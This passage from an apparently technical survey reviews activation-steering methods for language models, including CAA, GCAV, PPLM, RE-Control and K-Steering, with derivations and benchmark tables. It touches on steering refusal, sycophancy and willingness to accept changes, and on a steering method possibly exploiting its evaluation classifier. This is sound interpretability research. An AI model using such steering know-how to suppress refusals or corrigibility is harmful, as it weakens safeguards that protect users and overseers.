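| Refusal | 56 | 78 | 86 |

Adding the vector substantially affected most behaviours, but it slightly reduced sycophancy. Panickssery and colleagues nevertheless say that CAA worked consistently for all seven behaviours. They also searched for the best layer using the same test questions, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

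Combining a vector with a prompt often had a larger effect than using either alone. Willingness to accept changes rose from 57 percent to 79 percent with a system prompt, 83 percent with the vector, and 93 percent with both. Computing a vector took less than five minutes on one GPU, and steering had no significant effect on scores in a test of general knowledge. But larger multipliers made the writing in open-ended answers worse, so the researchers used only a narrow range.

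### A strength for each input

CAA adds the same vector however strongly the behaviour is already present, so the result depends on the original activation. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes this limitation. ActAdd, ITI and simple addition of the reading vector have it too. A vector strong enough for a very toxic prompt may be needlessly strong for a harmless one.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*, address this by bringing back the concept classifier. Their method, GCAV, begins with about 100 pairs of contrasting prompts, such as requests for insulting and for polite comments. For each layer, it trains a linear probe to distinguish the resulting activations e:

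P(e) = sigmoid(w · e + b)

The sigmoid function maps any number to a probability, w holds the learned weights, and b is a constant. In the GCAV-Input version, the labels depend only on the type of prompt. GCAV-Output first discards prompts whose responses didn't turn out as intended, so the classifier learns what precedes text that actually has the property.

The steering vector is v = w / ‖w‖, the classifier's weights scaled to length one. GCAV then looks for the smallest strength ε, positive or negative, at which e + ε · v reaches a target probability p₀. The sigmoid equals p₀ when its input is:

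s₀ = log( p₀ / (1 − p₀) )

Since w · v = ‖w‖, adding ε · v changes the classifier's input to:

w · (e + ε · v) + b = w · e + b + ε · ‖w‖

Setting this equal to s₀ and solving for ε gives:

ε = (s₀ − b − w · e) / ‖w‖

If the activation already meets the target, ε is zero and GCAV leaves it alone.

Suppose the property is toxicity, the target probability is at most 1 percent and ‖w‖ is 1.5. Then s₀ is −4.6. For a prompt with w · e + b = 2, the classifier's probability is 88 percent and ε = (−4.6 − 2) / 1.5 = −4.4. For a prompt with w · e + b = −1, the probability is 27 percent and ε is −2.4. For a prompt with w · e + b = −5, the probability is already below 1 percent, so ε is 0.

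Moving the activation along v is the shortest way to reach the target, because v is perpendicular to the surfaces on which the classifier's output is constant. PPLM needs repeated updates because its score depends on the cache through many nonlinear layers. GCAV's classifier takes the activation as its input, so GCAV can compute the edit with one formula. Like GCAV, MuCoLa stops pushing once a text meets a threshold, but it has to adjust the strength over many revisions.

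The formula guarantees only the classifier's output at that layer. The text may still be toxic if the classifier misclassifies the activation or if later layers counteract the change.

### Toxicity and sentiment

Zhang and colleagues tested GCAV on the 1,000 most toxic prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* and on 1,000 random ones. The next table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. Toxicity is the average score from Perspective API, and perplexity covers only the generated text.

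| Method | Toxicity (toxic prompts) | Perplexity (toxic prompts) | Toxicity (random prompts) | Perplexity (random prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.181 | 74.9 | 0.096 | 79.1 |
| Prompting | 0.191 | 91.2 | 0.101 | 93.4 |
| Arithmetic | 0.163 | 78.6 | 0.082 | 64.5 |
| ActAdd | 0.162 | 100.3 | 0.085 | 73.1 |
| GCAV-Input | 0.123 | 59.3 | 0.067 | 67.6 |
| GCAV-Output | 0.088 | 71.8 | 0.062 | 50.3 |

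GCAV-Output halved toxicity on the toxic prompts without raising perplexity, while ActAdd lowered toxicity by only a tenth. Asking the model to avoid toxic language slightly increased toxicity, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the toxic words in the instruction.

The benefit was much smaller for the base version of Llama 2, which has no chat training. On the toxic prompts, GCAV-Input lowered toxicity from 0.415 to 0.349, and GCAV-Output lowered it only to 0.396. Arithmetic, a weighted-decoding method, lowered it to 0.214, but it also tripled perplexity and often gave short, irrelevant replies such as "What?". Zhang and colleagues therefore excluded it from this comparison.

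The baselines don't include PPLM or any other method that follows a classifier's gradient during generation. Zhang and colleagues mention PPLM as an example of guided decoding and argue that such methods can harm fluency, but their own evidence for this comes from Arithmetic, which doesn't change activations.

For sentiment, the models continued the first 32 tokens of 1,000 negative film reviews in a positive tone. Perplexity here includes the prompt:

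| Method | Success, chat model (%) | Perplexity, chat model | Success, base model (%) | Perplexity, base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 52.8 | 2.7 | 47.8 | 3.7 |
| Arithmetic | 48.4 | 10.4 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| ActAdd | 42.4 | 24.9 | 45.5 | 3.7 |
| GCAV-Input | 50.1 | 16.7 | 46.9 | 4.4 |
| GCAV-Output | 55.7 | 5.1 | 48.3 | 4.0 |

The table doesn't fully support Zhang and colleagues' claim that their method consistently outperformed the others. Arithmetic had the highest success rate on the base model, though with very high perplexity, and prompting beat GCAV-Input on both models. GCAV-Output beat prompting by 2.9 points on the chat model and 0.5 on the base model.

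The table also has no figures for unsteered text. In Turner and colleagues' similar test, unsteered models succeeded in 42 to 45 percent of cases. If the same holds for Llama 2, GCAV's effect on sentiment was modest.

### Topics and several properties at once

For single topics, the paper gives examples instead of success rates. When asked to introduce a building, the model described a stadium if steered toward sports and a children's museum if steered toward children. When asked how to make a bomb, the model steered toward sports refused, but it mentioned "any other dangerous sports equipment" in its refusal.

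That reply shows a weakness of using a probability target to add a property. The formula pushes hardest when the text is furthest from having the property, so a question unrelated to sport gets the strongest push toward sport. CAT-PAW instead reduced the push wherever the topic didn't fit. GCAV's rule makes more sense for removing toxicity, because harmless prompts need little or no change.

GCAV can also control several properties at once. Steering vectors for different properties usually overlap, so adding one changes the classifier scores for the others. GCAV therefore chooses all the strengths jointly, minimising the sum of their sizes while ensuring that every classifier score meets its target. Each target is a linear condition on the strengths, so standard optimisation software can find them.

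To test this, Zhang and colleagues raised the target for sports step by step while keeping the settings for formality and positive sentiment fixed. With GCAV, the text became more about sports, and the other two properties stayed fairly stable. With ActAdd, a larger coefficient for sports barely affected the topic but changed formality and sentiment considerably.

It is less clear how much GCAV gains from setting the strength for each input. If this were the main advantage, more toxic prompts should be steered clearly more strongly. The correlation between a prompt's toxicity and the calculated strength was only 0.23 for GCAV-Input and 0.15 for GCAV-Output. A weak correlation is not necessarily a fault, since a mild prompt can still lead to a toxic response. But GCAV-Output, which reduced toxicity most on the chat model, used nearly constant strengths, mostly between 3 and 5. Its advantage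 over ActAdd may therefore come largely from a better direction, learned from about 100 pairs of prompts instead of one. A test with the same direction and a constant strength would separate the two effects, but the main experiments don't include such a test.

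## When a classifier gradient equals a steering vector

PPLM follows the gradient of a concept classifier, while GCAV adds a vector built from a concept classifier's weights. If the classifier is a linear probe on the same layer the method edits, the two operations are the same. If the classifier uses a later layer or its score is nonlinear, the gradient varies with the text, so no single stored vector can match it everywhere.

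### The gradient of a linear probe

A linear probe assigns an activation h the probability p = sigmoid(w · h + b). The expression inside the sigmoid equals the log-odds, log( p / (1 − p) ). Raising one entry of h slightly raises the log-odds by that entry's weight times the increase, so the gradient of the log-odds is w, whatever h is. PPLM uses log p as its score, and the chain rule gives:

∇ log p = (1 − p) · w

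This gradient points in the same direction as w but shrinks as the probe becomes more certain. With γ = 1, PPLM's update rule divides the gradient by its length, which cancels the factor 1 − p. Every step would then be the fixed vector α · w / ‖w‖.

As an example, take an activation with two entries, h = (1, 0), and a probe with w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1. The log-odds are 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so p is 0.40. Since w has length one, a normalised gradient step of length 2 gives:

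(1, 0) + 2 · (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6)

The log-odds are now 0.6 · 2.2 + 0.8 · 1.6 − 1 = 1.6, so p is 0.83. Adding the stored vector 2w leads to the same point. Ten steps of length 0.2 would end there too, because the gradient has the same direction at every step. For a target probability of 0.83, GCAV's formula also gives a strength of 2.

Without normalisation, a step of size 2 along the gradient of log p would move h by only 2 · 0.60 · w = 1.2w, raising p to 0.69. An activation that started at p = 0.90 would move by 0.2w. The unnormalised gradient is therefore a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. None of these cases requires a backward pass, since the gradient can be computed directly from the probe's weights.

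### The difference in means as a gradient

The difference in means is also the gradient of a score, although it involves no trained classifier. *ODESTEER* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats both kinds of vector as gradients of the log-density ratio, log( p₊(h) / p₋(h) ), which is positive where an activation h is more typical of positive examples than negative ones.

Suppose that both classes follow Gaussian distributions with means μ₊ and μ₋ and identity covariance, which means that all entries vary independently and by the same amount. Each log density is then −½ · ‖h − μ‖² plus a constant, and the gradient of the ratio is:

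∇ log( p₊(h) / p₋(h) ) = −(h − μ₊) + (h − μ₋) = μ₊ − μ₋

The activation h cancels out, leaving the difference in means. The same reasoning applies to linear probes, because logistic regression estimates the log-density ratio plus a constant that depends on the number of examples in each class. This constant does not affect the gradient.

Zhao and colleagues describe adding a steering vector as one step of Euler's method, which approximates a curved path with straight segments. When the gradient is constant, the path is straight and a single step is exact. Taking several steps is worthwhile only when the gradient changes along the path, as it does for the nonlinear score in their method, ODESteer.

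Identity covariance is a strong assumption, since real activations vary much more in some directions than in others and their entries are correlated. If the two classes share a covariance matrix Σ, the gradient is still constant but becomes Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋). This is the Fisher discriminant, which Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, describe as the best possible classifier direction for such data. If the classes have different covariances, h no longer cancels:

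∇ log( p₊(h) / p₋(h) ) = Σ₋⁻¹(h − μ₋) − Σ₊⁻¹(h − μ₊)

This gradient differs from one activation to the next. The difference in means can also point in a different direction from a good classifier's weights, even when both are fixed vectors.

### When the classifier reads a later layer

PPLM's trained classifier reads the last layer, so the effect of an edit to the cache has to pass through later layers first. Let f(h) be the later activation that results from the edited activation h. The chain rule now gives:

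∇ log p = (1 − p) · Jᵀw

J is the Jacobian of f, a matrix that lists how much each entry of the later activation changes when each entry of h rises slightly. Multiplying the classifier's weights by the transpose, Jᵀ, gives a direction at the edited layer.

For an edit to the residual stream, part of this direction stays constant. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so J = I + G, where I is the identity matrix and G is the contribution of the layers in between. This gives Jᵀw = w + Gᵀw, where w is the fixed vector from the previous case and Gᵀw depends on the text.

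Suppose one layer lies between h and the classifier, and it adds the second entry of h to the first only if the second is positive. Feedforward networks contain many switches of this kind. With w = (0.6, 0.8) as before, the gradient of the log-odds is (0.6, 1.4) at h = (1, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.8) at h = (1, −0.5). A stored vector could match one of these gradients or their average. Storing the average loses less when the gradients are more similar across texts.

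PPLM's gradient is further from a fixed steering vector than the formula suggests. PPLM's edits affect the model through attention, which multiplies activations by one another, and its score depends on the probabilities of the next word. When PPLM uses a word list, the score itself is also nonlinear. PPLM needs backward passes because its gradient therefore depends on the text.

### A concept with no single direction

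The gradient can also vary when the classifier reads the edited layer directly. For example, suppose the activations have two entries and the score is s = a₁ · a₂. The positive examples lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where s is 1, and the negative ones lie at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), where s is −1. The class depends on whether the two entries have the same sign, so neither entry predicts it alone.

Both classes have mean (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero and there is no vector to add. A linear probe also fails, because no straight line separates the two classes.

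The gradient of s is (a₂, a₁). At (1, −0.5), where s is −0.5, it equals (−0.5, 1), and a step of size 1 gives:

(1, −0.5) + (−0.5, 1) = (0.5, 0.5)

The score rises to 0.25. At the mirrored point, (−1, 0.5), the gradient is (0.5, −1), and a gradient step of the same size leads to (−0.5, −0.5), where the score is also 0.25. The two steps point in exactly opposite directions, so a small fixed vector that raises the score of one activation lowers that of the other, unless it leaves both nearly unchanged.

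Adding a large fixed vector such as (1.5, 1.5) would also give both points a positive score, but it moves them about twice as far as the gradient does, and neither averaging nor a linear probe would produce it. Taking too many gradient steps keeps raising the score even after the activation stops resembling any example. A second step from (0.5, 0.5) reaches the positive example at (1, 1), but a third overshoots to (2, 2), and later steps go further.

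### How well one direction fits real concepts

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a model represents each concept as one direction. If this were always true, a well-chosen vector would have roughly the same effect on every input. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin et al., 2024) tested this with CAA on 40 multiple-choice datasets and two chat models, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Qwen 1.5 (14 billion).

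For each question, they measured the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. They repeated this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line. Its slope, which they call steerability, is positive if the vector works as intended. The slopes varied widely within every dataset. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope, meaning that the vector made the desired answer less likely. Most earlier studies reported averages over a whole dataset, which hide this variation.

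Some of the variation had little to do with the concept. Steering often worked better when the desired answer was "Yes" rather than "No", and in one dataset on accepting changes, it worked better when the desired answer was B rather than A. Balancing the answers when computing the vectors didn't remove this bias. In many datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

Datasets that were easier to steer in one model tended to be easier to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. This suggests that the difficulty depends mainly on the concept or how the dataset expresses it. Vectors also worked fairly well after changes to the system prompt or the user's instructions, but they transferred better between prompts under which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This is a practical limitation because people usually steer a model toward something it wouldn't do otherwise.

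Tan and colleagues also explain why success on familiar inputs is weak evidence for the hypothesis. Almost any function is approximately linear over a small enough region, so a vector can work near the examples that produced it even if the concept has a different direction elsewhere.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause in the activations. They used 36 of these datasets and the same Llama model, and found that steering shifted about a third of the samples the wrong way, with a range of 3 to 50 percent across datasets. Steering tended to work better when the individual differences between positive and negative activations in the training data pointed in similar directions, and when the two classes were well separated along the steering vector.

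The first property relates to the four-point example, where opposite differences cancel completely in the average. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) measured how much the differences cancel in real data by dividing their average length by the length of the steering vector. If all the differences were identical, this ratio would be 1. It was about 2 for the datasets easiest to steer and above 4 for the hardest. If all the differences were equally long, a ratio of 4 would mean that their average cosine similarity to the steering vector is 0.25.

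More data of the same kind would not have helped much, because for most datasets a vector from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to one from 500 pairs. Changing the prompts changed the vector more. Braun and colleagues computed vectors with seven types of prompt, some of which included instructions or worked examples before the question, and the similarity between two vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. All seven types of vector had a positive effect on average, and none was clearly best. According to the thesis, they often succeeded on the same datasets but not on the same questions. For some pairs of prompt types, one vector tended to work badly on the questions where the other worked well.

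Braun concludes that a single global direction is too inflexible for many behaviours. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, offer a somewhat different explanation, based on 38 datasets and six newer models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Their best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖² / ( total variance of positives + total variance of negatives )

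The ratio's correlation with steerability was 0.76 across datasets, layers and models. An experiment to explain this correlation used artificial activations that mixed a known concept direction with many unrelated features. The ratio closely tracked how well the difference in means recovered the known direction, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Steering might therefore fail because unrelated features contaminate the vector, even if the concept has a single direction.

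The remedy depends on which explanation is right. A contaminated vector needs better contrasting examples, while a concept without a single direction needs a push that depends on the activation, as a nonlinear classifier's gradient does. The artificial data can't show which one is right, because it was built with one true direction. Nearly all of this evidence also comes from the probabilities of short answers such as "A" or "Yes", so it shows little about control over longer texts.

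### Why a good detector can steer badly

Adding a single direction to the activations may not change the model's behaviour, even if that direction separates the classes well. In Braun's thesis, the directions found by logistic regression and by the Fisher discriminant separated positive from negative activations with little overlap, even on datasets that were hard to steer. Adding the difference in means shifts the average negative activation onto the average positive one, so these classifiers would score the shifted activations as positive. But on the hard datasets, the model's answers often did not change accordingly.

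*RAPTOR* (2026) sets the steering strength separately at each layer to push a probe's probability to about 0.9999 or 0.0001, and it almost always succeeds. As with GCAV, however, reaching the target probability doesn't guarantee that the text will change as intended.

Li and colleagues compared several directions for ITI on LLaMA-7B, choosing the best strength for each. The score combines truthfulness and informativeness, as in their main test. The last column shows how far steering moved the model's predictions on ordinary web text, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence. The "unlabelled pairs" row is for a direction found from pairs of true and false answers without using their labels.

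| Direction | Score (%) | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 30.5 | 0.00 |
| Random | 31.2 | 0.02 |
| Unlabelled pairs | 33.4 | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 34.8 | 0.06 |
| Difference in means | 42.3 | 0.27 |

The probe's weights are the gradient of a classifier trained to recognise truthful answers. Steering with them raised the score by only 4.3 points, compared with 11.8 for the difference in means. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the difference in means also changed the model's other predictions more than four times as much. Still, Li and colleagues report that the difference in means could be used for stronger steering, and they suggest that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes the model to write truthfully.

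The covariance of the activations helps explain this. Suppose the positive and negative means differ by (1, 0), so the concept changes only the first entry. Within each class, both entries have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The Fisher discriminant is then proportional to (1, −0.8). It gives the second entry a large negative weight, although the classes don't differ there, because subtracting it removes much of the noise in the first. This raises accuracy from 69 percent, using the first entry alone, to 80 percent.

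However, steering along (1, −0.8) also lowers the second entry, which has nothing to do with the concept. Subtracting that entry helps to measure the concept, just as subtracting a jar's weight helps to measure the jam inside, but lowering the entry doesn't strengthen the concept.

Sadeghi and Becker tested whether real models behave like this. They constructed a range of directions between the two extremes:

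w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ · (μ₊ − μ₋)

A small λ fully accounts for the covariance, and a large λ gives the difference in means. In the two-entry example, the direction is (1, −0.8) at λ = 0 and (1, −0.4) at λ = 1, and it approaches (1, 0) as λ grows. The researchers compared all directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount, which removes the main flaw in the ITI comparison.

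The experiments used three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that steered best was closer to the difference in means than the direction that detected the concept best. For sentiment, however, an intermediate direction had a 27 to 56 percent stronger effect than the difference in means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used to compute the direction matched the prompts used for steering.

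Sadeghi and Becker's result concerns directions from this formula, and trained probes may behave somewhat differently. The result suggests that a more accurate linear classifier won't necessarily give a better gradient for steering. Part of the improvement in accuracy may come from entries that help to recognise the concept without helping to produce it.

The difference in means can also fail. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 questions about invented places and people, such as what the capital of "Norlandia" is. From the fifth layer on, a linear probe and the difference in means both distinguished invented names from real ones perfectly. But when the researchers added the difference in means to make the model decline such questions, the model declined fewer of them and made up more answers.

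One likely reason is that these vectors contrast two kinds of question, not two kinds of response. The direction that marks a name as unfamiliar may not be the one that leads to "I don't know". GCAV-Output's filter on responses is meant to prevent this mismatch. Galeone and colleagues built a direction from the model's output weights for typical refusal words, and it was nearly perpendicular to the detecting directions. But this angle was a poor guide to whether a behaviour can be steered, because it was also close to 90° for a behaviour that was easy to steer.

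That behaviour was the format of the model's output. A single direction, also taken from the output weights, detected whether the model would wrap its answer in code markers. Adding that direction removed the markers in every test. The same direction can therefore detect and control a simple choice near the output. However, *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that probe directions that detected hallucinations corrected none of them when used for steering, across models of several designs and sizes.

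Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found vectors that reliably detect a concept but reduce it in the model's output when added. They examined single attention heads in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and computed the difference in means for five concepts, including refusal, truthfulness and wealth-seeking. One vector in Qwen 2.5 ranked a random wealth-seeking example above a random contrasting one 97 percent of the time. Adding it made the model's answers steadily less wealth-seeking, and subtracting it made them more so.

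These inverted vectors have the wrong effect on average, so reversing their sign makes them useful. They differ from the failures that Tan and colleagues observed, where a vector had the wrong effect on some inputs. Torop and colleagues selected three inverted vectors for each of the 15 combinations of model and concept. Inverted vectors therefore occur in every combination, but this selection doesn't measure how common they are.

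Adding the vector v at the edited head always raises the score of a classifier there that uses v as its weights. It changes the score of a later head's classifier, with weights u, by approximately u · (Jv), where J is the Jacobian of the later head's activation with respect to the edited head's. This equals (Jᵀu) · v, the dot product of the later classifier's gradient with v, which can be negative.

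Torop and colleagues measure essentially this quantity without computing a gradient. They add v at several strengths, record how much the scores of good detectors in later layers change, and average the slopes. A negative average suggests that the vector is inverted, and the test requires no generated text. They tested 90 vectors, half of them inverted and half normal, and the sign was right for 82 percent.

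They then applied this check to ITI, which assumes that every vector promotes the concept it detects. Reversing the vectors with a negative average improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9 to 138 percent. The three exceptions all involved Qwen. The corrected method still adds fixed vectors, but their signs now depend on their effect on later layers, which PPLM's gradient also reflects.

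## Recomputing the gradient at every activation

Even a steering vector with the right sign pushes every activation in the same direction. Since 2024, several methods have again used a classifier's gradient, which can point in a different direction for each activation. These methods train a small network to score the activations of one layer and then edit that same layer, so they backpropagate only through the small network, whereas PPLM also backpropagates through the language model.

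The gradient therefore takes little computation. The scoring networks of the first two methods below have roughly 34 million and 1 million parameters, while the language models they steer have 3 to 7 billion. Even 30 gradient steps through the larger scoring network take less computation than one pass through a 7-billion-parameter model. But the score doesn't account for what later layers do with the edit, which can reverse its effect, as with the inverted vectors that Torop and colleagues found.

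Many of these networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. As long as an edit doesn't switch any unit on or off, the network is a linear function and its gradient is a fixed vector. The network is therefore equivalent to a large collection of steering vectors, and the activation determines which one applies.

### RE-Control: a network that predicts rewards

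Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the concept classifier with a value network in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*. This network uses the activation at the current token to predict the finished response's reward. Like FUDGE's classifier, it scores an unfinished text by its likely outcome.

The training data came from HH-RLHF, a collection of 161,000 prompts with human preferences between chatbot responses. The language model wrote one response to each prompt, and an existing reward model scored it. Kong and colleagues recorded the last layer's activation sₜ at every token of the response. Only the final token has a known reward r, so the target for each earlier token is the network's own prediction one token later:

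- Final token: V(sₜ) should equal r
- Earlier tokens: V(sₜ) should equal V(sₜ₊₁)

This is a form of the Bellman equation from control theory. Over many rounds of training, information about the reward spreads from the end of each response to its beginning.

During generation, the method, called RE-Control, starts with an edit u of zero and repeats one update:

u ← u + α · ∇V(s + u)

It makes 30 updates per token with a step size of 0.5 for Vicuna, and 200 updates with a step size of 0.2 for Falcon-7B-Instruct, another chat model. The update has no penalty for large edits, so only the small step size and limited number of updates keep u small. The value network learned from unsteered activations, so its predictions become less reliable as the edit grows. When Kong and colleagues raised the step size or the number of updates too far, the coherence and diversity of the text fell to almost zero.

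In these experiments, RE-Control edits only the last layer's activation, just before the matrix W turns it into logits. Since W(s + u) = Ws + Wu, the edit adds Wu to the logits. It affects later tokens only through the choice of the current one, whereas PPLM's edits stay in the cache. In this form, RE-Control is a kind of weighted decoding that uses a gradient to set the weights.

The next table gives the main results. The win rate is the share of 300 test prompts for which GPT-4 preferred the model's response to the dataset's human-preferred response. The fixed vector holds the weights of a linear regression that predicts the reward from the activation after the prompt. Controlled decoding scores candidate tokens with a separate model and reweights their probabilities.

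| Method | Win rate, Vicuna (%) | Reward, Vicuna | Hours, Vicuna | Win rate, Falcon (%) | Reward, Falcon | Hours, Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 57.6 | 5.89 | 0.60 | 42.3 | 3.44 | 0.67 |
| Prompting | 66.0 | 5.91 | 0.69 | 52.3 | 4.01 | 0.59 |
| Fixed vector | 64.3 | 5.91 | 0.65 | 52.6 | 3.45 | 0.56 |
| Controlled decoding | 74.6 | 6.11 | 32.13 | 49.6 | 4.40 | 48.13 |
| RE-Control | 75.6 | 6.21 | 0.85 | 58.0 | 3.51 | 1.93 |
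| RE-Control and prompting | 80.3 | 6.27 | 0.93 | 62.6 | 4.08 | 2.00 |

On Vicuna, RE-Control beat controlled decoding by three prompts and was 38 times faster. It beat the fixed vector by 11 points on Vicuna and 5 on Falcon, but with 300 prompts the smaller difference could be chance. The comparison with the fixed vector also doesn't isolate the benefit of recomputing the gradient, because the vector came from activations after the prompt alone, while the value network was trained on whole responses. On Falcon, RE-Control hardly raised the reward, which it is meant to maximise, and simple prompting raised the reward much more.

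RE-Control also needs far more data than a steering vector. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) notes that one RE-Control experiment used 349,000 prompts, which require storage and training time. *Pref-CTRL* (Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, 2026) keeps RE-Control's network and update but also trains the network on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, because human preferences usually come as such comparisons.

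### K-Steering: several properties in one classifier

*Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) presents K-Steering, a method for steering toward several properties at once. Because separate steering vectors can interfere with one another, K-Steering trains a single network to recognise all the properties. The network has two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units and one output logit per property. K-Steering trains it on the activation at the last token of each example but applies it at every token.

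K-Steering lowers a loss L, which is the average logit of the properties to avoid minus the average logit of the target properties:

aᵢ₊₁ = aᵢ − α · δⁱ · ∇L(aᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the activation after i steps, α is the steering strength, and δ makes later steps shorter. Unlike PPLM's log p, a logit has no upper limit, so the push continues even after the network's predicted probability that the property is present is close to 1.

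The loss also averages over all tokens in the sequence. The network scores each token's activation separately, so the averaging only divides every gradient by the number of tokens. Oozeer and colleagues say it lets the steering take the whole sequence into account, but the direction at one token doesn't depend on the activations at the others.

To remove a property, K-Steering can instead use a reflection, which needs only one gradient. If v is the gradient of the property's logit, the new activation is:

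a′ = a − 2 · (a · v) / (v · v) · v

For a = (3, 1) and v = (1, 1), the result is (−1, −3). The reflection reverses the part of the activation along v and keeps the activation's length the same. Deleting that part, as in *Representation Engineering*, would give (1, −1). The published rule applies whatever the sign of that part, so if the activation already points away from the property, as (−1, −3) does, the reflection turns it back to (3, 1) and strengthens the property.

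In a test on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the reflection removed six of ten debating styles better than deleting the difference in means did. For conversational tones, deletion was better in five of six cases and tied in the sixth.

### Choosing the strength and judging the result

The main experiments used a single gradient step at one layer. Oozeer and colleagues built two datasets for these experiments. ToneBank has 1,184 questions that a model can answer in different tones, such as casual or expert, and DebateMix has 978 debate questions with ten styles of argument.

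For each method and combination of properties, a 12-step binary search looked for the largest strength that kept the text coherent, typically between 0.1 and 1,024. At each step, the model generated 20 texts and GPT-4o-mini scored their coherence. If more than one text scored below a threshold, the search tried a lower strength. Otherwise, it tried a higher one.

The next table shows how much steering raised the average probability of the target properties, according to a classifier that reads the last layer. CAA combined several properties by averaging their vectors.

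| Dataset and model | One, CAA | One, K-Steering | Two, CAA | Two, K-Steering | Three, CAA | Three, K-Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToneBank, OLMo 2 7B | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| ToneBank, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| ToneBank, Mistral 7B | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| DebateMix, OLMo 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
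| DebateMix, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

K-Steering did better than CAA in 14 of 15 cases. Oozeer and colleagues say it did better in all 15, but their table shows CAA ahead for two tones on Mistral. A bigger problem is that the evaluation classifier, though it was trained on separate examples, has the same design and training method as the classifier whose gradient K-Steering follows, so the two may share weaknesses that K-Steering exploits.

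As a check, the researchers took the combination of properties with the largest gap between the methods in each of the 15 cases and had GPT-4o-mini rate the texts. Its ratings matched the classifier's ranking in 10 cases and favored CAA in the other five. Random choices would match in at least 10 of 15 cases about 15 percent of the time, and these were the cases where a real difference should have been easiest to see. For single debating styles on Llama, the classifier's average gain was 0.56 for K-Steering and 0.02 for CAA, but GPT-4o-mini's scores for the selected texts were almost equal, at 0.37 and 0.38.

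K-Steering's average accuracy on 171 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, matched the unsteered model's to three decimal places for one, two and three tones, while CAA lowered accuracy by up to 4.5 points on Llama. K-Steering may have matched so exactly because it barely affected these short answers.

### Repeated steps

Oozeer and colleagues also tried up to ten gradient steps on one pair of debating styles. At strengths of 1 or less, each extra step tended to improve the result a little. The best scores came from two steps at strengths of 2.6 and 3.0. At higher strengths, repeated steps soon made the text incoherent, and the score fell to zero. Extra steps similarly overshot in the four-point example from the previous section.

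Extra steps brought no clear gain once the strength was well chosen. Over six pairs of styles, the best multi-step settings at one layer averaged 0.73, while a single K-Steering step at every layer averaged 0.75 and CAA at every layer averaged 0.78. GPT-4o-mini gave these scores, which combine success, strength and coherence. K-Steering's compute grows in proportion to the number of steps, and Oozeer and colleagues report that it is several orders of magnitude more than adding a vector requires. Adding a vector takes almost no compute, however, so one or a few K-Steering steps still take little compared with running the language model.

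### K-Steering in a later comparison

Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, compared K-Steering with CAA and their own method. ORBIT uses no gradients. It finds the space spanned by the steering directions for all the target properties and rotates the activation within that space, which leaves the activation's length unchanged. CAA and K-Steering used the same kind of strength search as in the original study, but GPT-4o-mini judged the generated text directly, on a scale from 0 to 10. These are the scores for one or two tones from ToneBank:

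| Model | Tones | Unsteered | CAA | K-Steering | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 3.80 | 5.75 | 4.59 | 6.11 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2 | 5.06 | 5.72 | 4.91 | 5.94 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1 | 4.10 | 6.88 | 4.10 | 7.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2 | 5.07 | 6.00 | 5.05 | 6.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 3.86 | 5.80 | 4.16 | 6.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 4.98 | 5.67 | 4.90 | 6.09 |

The full comparison also covers three tones and a set of personality traits such as humour and deception, for 18 cases in total. K-Steering scored below CAA in 17 of them and tied in one. On both Llama models, its texts were less coherent than CAA's in most cases.

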